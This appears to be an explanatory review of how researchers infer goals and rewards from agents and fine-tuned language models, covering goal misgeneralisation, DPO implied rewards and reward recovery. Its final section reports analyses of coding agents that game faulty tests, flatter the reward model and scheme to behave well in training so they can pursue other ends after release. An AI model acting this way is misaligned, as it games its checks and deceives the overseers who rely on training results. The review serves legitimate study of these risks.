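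The numbers can be very wrong, however. Consider someone whose choices follow the Boltzmann model with a temperature of 1, except that she accidentally presses the wrong button 1 per cent of the time. In one choice, the better option is worth 2 more than the alternative. She picks it about 87 per cent of the time, and an observer who doesn't know about these accidents infers a difference of 1.9. In another choice, the better option is worth 1,000 more. She picks it 99 per cent of the time, and the observer infers a difference of 4.6. The second choice matters 500 times as much as the first, but the observer concludes that it matters about 2.4 times as much. Anyone who used these numbers to weigh a small gain against a slight risk of disaster could make a terrible choice.

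A small error about patience can be just as serious. Suppose someone discounts the future by 2 per cent a day and is indifferent between a reward of 1 today and a larger reward in 500 days. The larger reward must be worth about 24,000 to her, but an observer who thinks she discounts by 1 per cent a day will infer that it is worth only about 150.

The observer may also assume the wrong form of discounting. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. Someone who discounts by a fixed percentage each day would choose the larger sum in both cases or in neither, because the sums are one day apart each time. An observer who assumes this model might treat one of the choices as a random mistake, or infer that the person values being paid today for its own sake. Behavioural scientists often describe people who choose this way as hyperbolic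 discounters, whose discount rate falls as the delay grows. Skalse and Abate cite work by Evans and colleagues that infers rewards using an approximation of hyperbolic discounting, and work by Singh and colleagues that allows for different attitudes to risk.

The observer can also be wrong about the person's situation. Freedman and colleagues (2020) showed that the results can be catastrophic when the observer is mistaken about which options the person had. For example, if Maya had left her umbrella at the office on Friday, she could not have taken it on Monday morning, and we would be wrong to infer anything about how much she minds the rain.

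More realistic models of human behaviour seem to help. Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021) tested many models from psychology. They confirmed that the wrong model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and found that these errors shrink as the model gets closer to the truth.

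## Game-playing networks trained where two goals coincide

Engineers who train a neural network to play a video game know what they rewarded, whereas someone observing a person has to guess what that person wants. The engineers can also test the trained network in any level they like. But the network may have learned a different goal that coincides with theirs only in training, as in the example of the maze with red doors.

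### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. They trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a few routes. The coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward.

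They then moved the coin to a random place in each level. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one.

Counting how often the agent gets the coin can hide the effect, because the coin often lies in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a crude program that chose at random between three rightward moves. The trained agent's skill at staying alive could easily account for the difference, so its score need not mean that it had partly learned to look for coins. In one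 level it jumped against the end wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much better at reaching it in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins scattered over only the last 20 per cent of each level could then find coins anywhere. So the networks could learn to seek the coin, but in the original levels they got no more reward for this than for running to the end.

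Langosco and colleagues found similar results in other games. An agent trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Another, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 per cent of 102 trials. In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key, although half of them were useless. Collecting keys had been a good way to earn reward while they were scarce, though it was never exactly the same as opening chests.

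### What breaks the tie

These goals are like losses A and C in the two-weight example, whose minima coincide only under present conditions. The reward was correct, and the agents scored badly on it once the coin moved. The coincidence explains why an agent could learn to head for the end of the level, but not why it did so when seeking the coin would have worked just as well. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever goal is easier to learn, perhaps because it depends on simpler features or provides more frequent feedback.

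There were also more than two candidate goals, since the agent might have learned either to reach the end wall or to go as far right as it could. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these two by letting the agent pass through the wall.

| Candidate goal | Coin at the end | Coin moved | Coin moved and wall passable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
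| Reach the end wall | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Stops at the wall |
| Go as far right as possible | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes through the wall |

The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

Some candidate goals would not occur to a human observer. An agent that chooses a yellow gem over a red line may not prefer colour to shape in general. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to find a yellow line in a simplified maze. The agents differed only in their random seed, which determined each network's starting weights and the levels it trained on. Most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

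A computer image stores yellow as red and green in separate channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think that some agents had learned to find the yellow line through the red channel and others through the green one. An agent that relied on red would barely detect a green line and would go to the gem. In a further test on black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines explained about half of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line, so other factors probably mattered too. Exceptions were rare. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

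Earlier training can also affect which of two coinciding goals an agent learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one kind of coloured shape in a maze, then trained copies of them to reach another. Features of the first target still attracted the agents after the second stage. If the two targets shared a feature, that feature attracted the agents more, and the new feature less, than if they had trained only on the second target.

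A simplified version of Brown and Young's model shows how this could happen. Suppose an object's value to the agent is the sum of one number for its colour and one for its shape. All the numbers start at 0, and training on an object raises its two numbers equally until they add up to 4. After training on red crosses, "red" and "cross" are both 2. If the agent then trains on red diamonds, which start with a value of 2, "red" rises to 3 and "diamond" to 1. The agent now values red crosses at 5 and red diamonds at 4, even though it trained on the diamonds last. Without the first stage, "red" and "diamond" would both have been 2.

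The full model also allows networks to learn some features faster than others and to confuse similar features. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the choices of agents with two stages better than the other models they tried. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. All the experiments used one kind of network in one kind of maze.

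### Habits or goals

The CoinRun network may have only a habit of running right and no goal, since a program with just that habit collected almost as many coins. This explanation is less convincing for the mazes, where the route to the top right corner often leads away from it first. An agent with only a habit of going up and right would get stuck in dead ends.

Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent was heading for some square, with occasional mistakes, or it was a "device" with a fixed response to whatever was in front of it. The test gave the first explanation a probability of more than 99.9 per cent for paths that led efficiently to a goal's former position, and about 7 per cent for a policy that had memorised one route and wandered at random elsewhere. But they had scripted these paths themselves in a small grid.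 They did not run the test on the CoinRun networks, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

Brown and Young offered each trained agent all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that had never been targets in training. A single score for each object was enough to predict which of two objects an agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the pairs that Brown and Young had held back. An agent with a separate habit for each pair might instead have chosen the first object over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Training didn't require consistent choices, because the agents had learned to reach only one rewarded object at a time. The networks may not calculate such scores, since separate attractions to red things and to crosses would also produce consistent choices.

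*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a goal by how much better it predicts an agent's behaviour than the assumption that the agent acts at random. If a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its score for the goal of getting cheese is 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, its score is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because the method adjusts the mouse's assumed competence to compensate.

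This measure can't distinguish between goals that coincide. In the CoinRun training levels, getting the coin and reaching the end would have the same score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because always failing to get the cheese counts as equally good evidence that the cheese matters. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same reversal in interpretations of people.

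*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes that there is no objective way to measure goal-directedness, but describing an agent by a goal can still be more or less useful for predicting what it will do in new levels. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent for which it was not useful. The agent had learned to cross a room with lava and a goal in fixed places. Its policy was a decision tree that a person could read, and the tree showed that the agent had learned how to get through this particular room, not the general task. When the researchers moved the lava or the goal, the agent got stuck. They present this as goal misgeneralisation, but by Langosco and colleagues' distinction it looks more like a loss of capability, whereas the CoinRun agents continued to reach the end of new levels.

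### What reading the network adds

Researchers can also look for the goal inside the network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, which had trained with cheese placed anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. In about 5,000 new mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which still mattered after the researchers controlled for walking distance. An agent that weighed the cheese against the effort of reaching it would have no reason to care about straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze affects which one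 it pursues.

The researchers examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. High values in 11 of the channels marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in these 11 channels with those from a maze with the cheese in a different place. This changed the agent's most likely move at the point where it had to choose in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. Values from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed the move in only 11 per cent.

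Mini and colleagues could redirect the agent by raising a single number out of 32,768. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the cheese was more effective, so other parts of the network must also track where it is.

These channels represent where the cheese is, but not how much reaching it is worth compared with reaching the corner. In another experiment, the researchers calculated how the network's activity changed when cheese was present, and subtracted this change while the agent was in a maze. The agent became much less likely to go to the cheese, often acting as if there were none. If the change had represented how strongly the agent was drawn to cheese, adding more of it should have made the agent seek cheese more often, but it did not.

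The CoinRun networks contained something closer to a ranking of outcomes. Each network had two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward and helps to train the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic assigned much higher values to the end of a level than to anywhere else, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But the critic's highest values were for positions just before the end wall, while the actor went straight through the wall whenever it could. An observer who took the critic's estimates for the agent's objective would have predicted that the agent would stop before the wall.

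One might expect a network that plans ahead to have a clearer objective. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The agent had no built-in planning procedure. Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from its internal activity where it would walk and which way it would push each box. The predictions improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which suggests that it was refining a plan.

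In 200 levels with a short and a long walking route, they then edited the network's activity so that it represented a plan to take the long one. When they edited the layer where this worked best, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for random edits. In 200 similar levels with two routes for a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent. The plans therefore affect what the agent does and are not just a by-product of its decisions.

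Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar network plans. The network extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, which lets another path develop. If two paths conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. The connections that extend a path in a straight line are stronger than those that make it turn, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

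This explains some of how the network selects a path, and other channels mark the positions of the targets. But the plan for one puzzle doesn't reveal how the agent would choose between a quick solution that might fail and a slow one certain to work, or between placing three boxes now and all four later. To find out, researchers would have to give the agent these choices, or find the part of the network that makes such choices and show that it controls behaviour.

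### Training on levels where goals come apart

If an agent could have learned several goals, its designers can try to list those goals and choose one. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 CoinRun levels with the coin moved, without giving it any reward. Their algorithm produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. A person could choose between them by looking at a picture of success under each. After further training on the right candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of test levels. Without a human choice, an agent that maximised the average of the two candidates got the coin in 65.42 per cent. Both agents had an advantage over the standard one because they had practised with the coin in new places. The algorithm is proprietary, and the test used a single game with two fairly obvious candidates.

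Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a method that doesn't require anyone to name the rival goal. It uses regret, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's expected score. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret in those levels and a regret of at most 1 in the others, so its average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that tolerates a shortfall of 0.01 may never correct this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that an agent with the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal if the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the tolerated shortfall.

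Minimax-regret training instead trains the agent to minimise its regret in the levels where it is highest. An automated adversary searches for these levels while the agent learns. If the agent always goes to the corner, the adversary can choose levels with the cheese elsewhere until the agent learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works if the training gets close enough to its optimum. An ideal agent that sees the whole level could have zero regret in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within 0.01 of that has a regret of at most 0.01 in each level, and therefore in any mixture of levels it meets later.

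They compared this approach with ordinary training in three simple games. Ordinary training needed the goals to differ in about 10 per cent of levels in two of the games, and in about 1 per cent in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method they tried succeeded with 1 per cent. The most advanced method also made random edits to difficult levels and used the best possible score for each level. It succeeded in all three games at every non-zero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

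A real adversary would not have access to the best possible score, so current methods estimate it from the highest score the agent has achieved in the level. This worked badly in a game with keys and chests. Agents rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated the regret in those levels. With these estimates, the method that edits levels did worse than ordinary training. If no training level separated the two goals, the adversary could succeed only if its edits could create one that did.

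The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the levels that separate the goals. This is reasonable for cheese in a maze, but less so if the reward comes from someone's judgement of the agent's work. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that an agent may then learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation in training was correct. These two goals differ only in situations that the evaluator would judge wrongly, and there the reward would favour simulating the evaluator.

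## A fine-tuned language model: the reward its weights imply

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further to make its answers more useful. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. Researchers had to run experiments to find out what game-playing networks had learned to pursue. For a fine-tuned language model, a short formula gives a reward that the model's behaviour maximises exactly. But the formula does this for almost any model, including models that were never trained on a reward.

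### A penalty for leaving the reference model

Reward models are accurate only for answers similar to those they learned from. Developers therefore penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point, the reference model. Let r(x, y) be the reward for giving answer y to prompt x, and let π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) be the probabilities of that answer under the tuned model and the reference. For each prompt, training tries to maximise the average over the tuned model's answers of

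r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

where β is a positive number that sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is zero if they give the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

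Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this expression for r in the quantity that training maximises shows that π* is the best policy. The reference model cancels, leaving β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*.

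Given a tuned model, its reference model and β, we can use the second equation to find a reward for which the tuned model is optimal, β log(π/π_ref). The tuned model is also optimal for this reward plus any function of the prompt, because such a function changes the reward of every answer to a given prompt by the same amount. The formula closely resembles the one for noisy agents, with the penalty in place of the entropy bonus.

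Rafailov and colleagues used this relation to train language models without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), treats β log(π/π_ref) as the reward and adjusts the language model until these rewards predict which answers people prefer. The unknown Z(x) cancels because people compare two answers to the same prompt.

### One tuned model, several implied rewards

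Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B 50 per cent of the time each, and the tuned model gives A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent. The implied reward is β ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47β for A and β ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92β for B. The gap between them is β ln 4, which is about 0.14 if β is 0.1 and 1.39 if β is 1.

In DPO's model of human choice, people prefer A 53 per cent of the time if the gap is 0.14 and 80 per cent of the time if it is 1.39. We can't tell from the two language models which gap is right. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default but to 0.5 for summarising forum posts, so someone who confused the two settings would get the gap wrong by a factor of five.

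Changing the reference can even reverse the sign of the difference in implied reward between A and B. The table shows this difference, A minus B, for the same tuned model.

| Reference model's probabilities for A and B | Gap if β = 0.1 | Gap if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.14 | 1.39 |
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | −0.08 | −0.81 |

In the last row, tuning made A less likely, so the implied reward is higher for B, even though the tuned model still produces A four times as often as B.

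Outsiders often have no access to the reference model. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the common workaround of setting π_ref to 1 for every answer. The reward then depends only on the tuned model's probabilities, and the gap is the same as with a 50–50 reference. If the real reference gave A 90 per cent of the time, this convention would favour the wrong answer. Even developers sometimes lack a suitable reference. For an experiment on dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues had to make one by training an off-the-shelf model on the answers that people had preferred.

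### Every tuned model is optimal for something

The calculation doesn't depend on how the tuned model got its probabilities. If a model π gives positive probability to the same answers as its reference π_ref, we can set r to β log(π/π_ref). Then π_ref e^(r/β) equals π. Its probabilities add up to 1, so Z is 1 and π is the optimal policy. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) accordingly defines an implicit reward for any policy. Language models normally meet the positive-probability condition because the last step of their calculation gives every possible token a positive probability.

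The model in the example could therefore have reached 80 and 20 per cent in many ways. Its developers might have used reinforcement learning with a reward gap of 1.39 and a β of 1. They might have trained it, without a reward, to imitate texts in which A appears 80 per cent of the time. Or they might have added random noise to its weights and happened to get these numbers. The formula gives the same implied reward in each case.

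The formula can also give the wrong reward for a model that was trained on one. If the reward gap was 1.39 and β was 0.1, the best policy would favour A by about a million to one. If the developers stopped training when the model chose A 80 per cent of the time, the formula would give a gap of 0.14, a tenth of the true figure, even with the correct β and reference.

The existence of an implied reward is no evidence that a model was trained on that reward or pursues it. The reward restates the difference between two sets of probabilities, so one can be computed for any two sets. A simple description of the reward would be better evidence. If "avoid insults" accounted for how the probabilities changed across thousands of varied prompts, we would have reason to think that something in training had discouraged insults, because most arbitrary changes have no such description. We would still not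 know whether the developers had used a reward or examples of polite text.

### What the implied reward is good for

An implied reward shows which answers tuning made more likely, and it can help make the same change in another model. Suppose a second reference model gives A 90 per cent of the time. With a reward gap of 1.39 and a β of 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by four, from 9:1 to 36:1, so A's probability rises to about 97 per cent. Being wrong about the original β doesn't change this result, as long as we use the same value to calculate the reward and to train the second model. The ambiguity in scale still matters for working out how strongly people prefer A.

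Researchers have found other uses for the implied reward. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the gap in this reward between two answers to select data for further training. The log ratio for a whole answer is also the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, so we can score each token separately. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites evidence that these scores can assign credit to the tokens that matter most. This division of credit is partly a convention, since potential shaping can move reward between tokens without changing which answer to a prompt scores higher. *rePIRL* (2026), which learns rewards from the reasoning of expert models, argues that an explicit reward can be useful even when copying the expert would be easier, because developers can combine it with other rewards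 to teach a model something the expert does badly.

However, an implied reward can be poor at ranking new answers. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on a diverse set of preferences. The implied reward of Tulu 3 8B, a model tuned with DPO, agreed with the preferred answer in 55.38 per cent of pairs, not much better than guessing. A dedicated reward model of about the same size scored 69.97 per cent. The two models also differ in their training, which may explain some of the gap, but *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also reports that implied rewards often generalise worse than dedicated reward models.

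### Trying to recover a known reward

Researchers test whether inverse reinforcement learning can reveal how a language model was trained by tuning a model on a known reward, then trying to recover that reward from the model's answers. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Insights from the Inverse* with two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Their reward came from a classifier that penalised toxic language. To recover it, they trained a new scoring layer, on top of the untuned model's internal features, to score non-toxic text from the tuned model higher than toxic text from the untuned one.

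The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84.15 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52 per cent for the larger. Both were slightly more accurate than the classifier that had provided the true reward. An exact copy of that classifier would have made the same mistakes, so these figures measure how well the recovered rewards detect toxicity, not how closely they match the true reward. Joselowitz and colleagues also chose to look for toxicity, so their test would not have shown whether tuning had changed the models' politics as well.

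They then used the recovered rewards to tune fresh copies of the models. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts fell from 12.38 per cent to 6.15 with the recovered reward and 6.71 with the true one. For the larger model, it fell from 23.65 per cent to 22.29 with the recovered reward and 22.16 with the true one. Because neither reward changed the larger model much, its results are a weak test of whether the two rewards have the same effect.

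A single run of the method on the smaller model produced 60 reward functions, one for each pass through the data. Eight of them classified sentences about equally well but scored them quite differently. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded text that wasn't toxic. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength, because developers can choose the reward that suits their needs. That is reasonable for someone who wants to build a less toxic model, but it doesn't help an auditor find out which reward the original developers used.

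In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), who include several of the same researchers, tried to measure the ambiguity directly by inferring a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They assumed the reward was a weighted sum of fixed text features, and updated their estimates of the weights using pairs of answers, one from a tuned model and one from an untuned model. The true reward was again a toxicity classifier. The average of the inferred rewards scored the tuned model's answer higher in 75.2 per cent of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77.3 per cent for one with 8 billion. With a reward for helpfulness, the figure was about 73 per cent for both models.

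Bou and colleagues measured the spread of the distribution by the log-determinant of its covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution narrows. For the smaller model, the log-determinant was −196 after they processed the data in a single round and −897 after five rounds, each starting from the result of the last. Accuracy was almost the same in both cases. They conclude that the extra rounds greatly reduced the ambiguity about the reward.

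One reason for doubt is that their approximation treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent. Suppose that two features always have the same value. The reward then depends only on the sum of their weights, and no amount of data can reveal the difference between the weights. If each weight starts with a variance of 1 and the data measure the sum with a variance of 0.01, the standard deviation of the difference should stay at 1.41. An approximation with independent weights gives 0.14, and the next round would start from this overly small uncertainty. The distribution can therefore narrow even where the data provide no information. Its scale also depends on an assumed temperature. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features may be too simple for complex behaviour.

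The retraining experiment is more persuasive evidence that the later rewards were better. A model trained on the first round's reward learned to avoid toxic words by producing meaningless fragments. With rewards from later rounds, the model wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. Ranking existing answers is an incomplete test of a reward, because training can lead a model to produce answers unlike any in the data.

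In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) directly compared recovered rewards with the true ones. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model separately on five known reward models. For each prompt, they took one answer from the tuned model and four from the untuned one, and trained a separate network to pick out the tuned model's answer. The ideal score for this task is log(π/π_ref) plus a function of the prompt. Their method therefore estimates the implied reward from samples, without using either model's probabilities.

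The rank correlation between recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 83.8 to 87.8 per cent of pairs. Models trained on the recovered rewards won 45.8 to 49.2 per cent of comparisons with the original tuned models. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and a score of 50 per cent would mean that it had no preference. The method recovers the reward divided by β, which leaves the scale undetermined, and neither the correlations nor the agreement on pairs can show an error in scale.

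These results are impressive, but the experiment satisfied the method's main assumption, because the tuned models had trained on a reward with a penalty for moving away from a known reference model. Beigi and colleagues accept that many rewards can lead to the same model, and aim only to find one that explains the change in behaviour. Another of their experiments shows how little such a reward reveals about training. They used DPO to make a copy of a tuned model, treating the tuned model's answers as preferable to the untuned model's. The copy won 49.6 per cent of comparisons with the original, although it had never trained on the original's reward model. If we applied their method to the copy, we would expect to recover much the same reward.

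An auditor may still find such a reward useful. Beigi and colleagues broke the recovered rewards down into features and looked for signs of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward, such as by padding its answers. The features they flagged gave a hacked answer a higher score than an ordinary one 86 to 91 per cent of the time. But they needed known hacked answers to find them, typically 100 to 500. The method is therefore less suited to flaws nobody has anticipated, or to the hidden objectives that some researchers plant in models to test auditors.

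### Reading a reward from next-token probabilities

Learning to predict the next token is a form of imitation, so we can apply inverse reinforcement learning to it. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) extracted rewards while fine-tuning language models to imitate text. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Generalist Reward Models* that any language model trained by next-token prediction already contains a reward model.

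At each step, a language model calculates a number for every possible next token, known as its logit, and gives tokens with higher logits exponentially higher probabilities. A noisy agent turns the values of its actions into choices in the same way. Li and colleagues therefore treat a token's logit as its value, and subtract the value of the resulting text to get the token's reward. When we add up these rewards over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel, as they do in potential shaping. The total is

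α log π(y|x) + V(x)

where α is an assumed temperature and V(x) depends only on the prompt. Apart from this last term, it is the implied reward with π_ref set to 1 and α in place of β. The answers that get the highest reward are simply those that the model is most likely to give.

Li and colleagues accept that an expert's policy doesn't determine its true reward, but they prove a more limited result for an expert who acts like the noisy agent. If a language model's probabilities are close enough to this expert's, comparing answers by the reward the model's weights imply gives nearly the same results as comparing them by the expert's true reward.

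The rewards of individual tokens are more ambiguous than the totals. Adding 5 to every logit at one point in a text changes none of the model's probabilities but moves reward from one token to another. *LC-ERD* (2026) uses the same mathematics as Li and colleagues to conclude that pre-training builds a reward function that captures the logical consistency of the data. That conclusion is too strong, because the calculation would also produce a reward from a network with random weights.

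Li and colleagues tested the method on RM-Bench, which measures how well reward models identify the better of two answers. The reward they derived from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions, scored 70.2 per cent, and the best of the four trained reward models in their comparison scored 70.1. Scores are based on the benchmark's labels for which answer is better, so a high score shows that the model's probabilities contain useful information about quality, whatever objective produced them.

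The reward also changes with the instructions in the prompt. When Li and colleagues gave the model instructions for academic work, its reward matched 76.89 per cent of preferences in an academic data set. With instructions for entertainment, the figure fell to 30.41 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The weights were the same in both cases, so calling either reward the model's own objective would be misleading.

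In another experiment, they trained a language model for mathematics on the reward derived from its own probabilities, and its average score on five sets of problems rose from 33.0 to 38.8 per cent. The method derives this reward by assuming that the model is already optimal for the reward plus an entropy bonus. Training can change the model's behaviour only because it leaves the bonus out, so the higher score does not show that the model had a goal it was not yet fully pursuing.

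Suppose a model gives A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, and trains on its own reward with α and β both equal to 1. The odds of A rise from 4:1 to 16:1, so the model gives A about 94 per cent of the time. This helps if the model's most likely answer is usually correct, which may explain some of the improvement in mathematics. If A is a common misconception, the same training makes the model repeat it more often, and Li and colleagues warn that their method could amplify biases in this way.

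## Language models whose motives could differ while their training behaviour is the same

The implied-reward formula assigns a reward to any fine-tuned model, even one that isn't trying to achieve anything, but developers also want to know what motives a model has. A coding agent that does well in training may want to help its users, to get high scores, or to be released so that it can pursue some other goal. If these motives lead to the same behaviour in training, developers can't tell from the training record which one the agent has.

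### A coding agent and its possible motives

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, builds on the behavioural selection model, which researchers there introduced in December 2025. In this model, an AI's behaviour comes from many computations inside its network, called cognitive patterns. Training strengthens or weakens each pattern according to the behaviour it causes. A motive is a pattern that favours actions predicted to lead to a particular result.

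To predict which motives will survive training, we first trace the effects of the agent's actions. For example, a coding agent's reward might be the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. A higher reward leads training to strengthen the patterns behind the agent's actions. Those patterns then have more influence over the released agent, and so more effect on the world. Next, we ask what each candidate motive would make the agent do in training, and how much this would strengthen the motive. Finally, we consider how likely each motive was to arise.

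Suppose a task has ten tests, one of them faulty. An honest solution passes nine tests and gets 5 from the reward model, for a total of 14. A shortcut that also satisfies the faulty test earns 15, and adding notes that flatter the reward model raises this to 16. The table shows what agents with different motives would submit if they understood how the reward works. It also shows how they would respond to what Redwood Research calls an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer high reward for a harmful act and the agent knows that accepting may stop its release.

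| What the agent wants | Submission in training | Response to an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| High reward on the present task | Flattering shortcut | Accepts |
| Influence after release | Flattering shortcut | Refuses |
| A distant end that its influence would serve | Flattering shortcut | Refuses |
| To pass tests and to please the scorer, as separate drives | Flattering shortcut | Depends on the drives |
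| What the developers intended | Honest solution | Refuses |

Redwood Research calls an agent a fitness-seeker if it wants to be selected or wants a close cause of selection, such as reward. A schemer wants something that selection would help it achieve, such as a world with more paperclips, so it behaves well in training. A patchwork of narrower drives can do equally well if they cover every situation that comes up in training.

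An agent with the intended motive gets less reward than agents with the other motives only because the reward is flawed. If all ten tests were correct and flattery didn't work, the honest solution would get the most reward, and the intended motive would be in the compatible set too. But training would still give the developers no evidence that the agent had this motive.

Fitness-seekers could also differ in whether they want a high reward for the whole task or a high return on each action. An action's return is the discounted total of the rewards that follow it, and reinforcement learning often strengthens actions according to their return. The two aims lead to the same choices if the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting. But if rewards come at several points and the discount factor is 0.9 per step, a return-seeker would prefer a reward of 9 now to a reward of 10 two steps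 later, which is worth only 8.1. Redwood Research suggests that return-seekers might be less likely to take over, because an agent that cares about one action at a time has less reason to make its actions work together, but it calls this argument fragile.

### Reward as a cause rather than a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) objects to the assumption that training with reward produces an agent that wants reward. Training strengthens the computations that came before a reward. If a robot gets a reward whenever it picks up rubbish, training may strengthen a link between seeing rubbish and reaching for it. The robot can have this link without any concept of reward.

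This objection fits within the behavioural selection model, since Turner's robot has one of the narrow drives that make up a patchwork. It also highlights what the agent tries in training. Suppose an agent takes a certain shortcut once in a million attempts on average, and training consists of 100,000 attempts. There is about a 90 per cent chance that it never takes the shortcut, and then the reward for taking it has no effect on the agent. An agent can therefore finish training with a motive that leads to much less than the highest possible reward.

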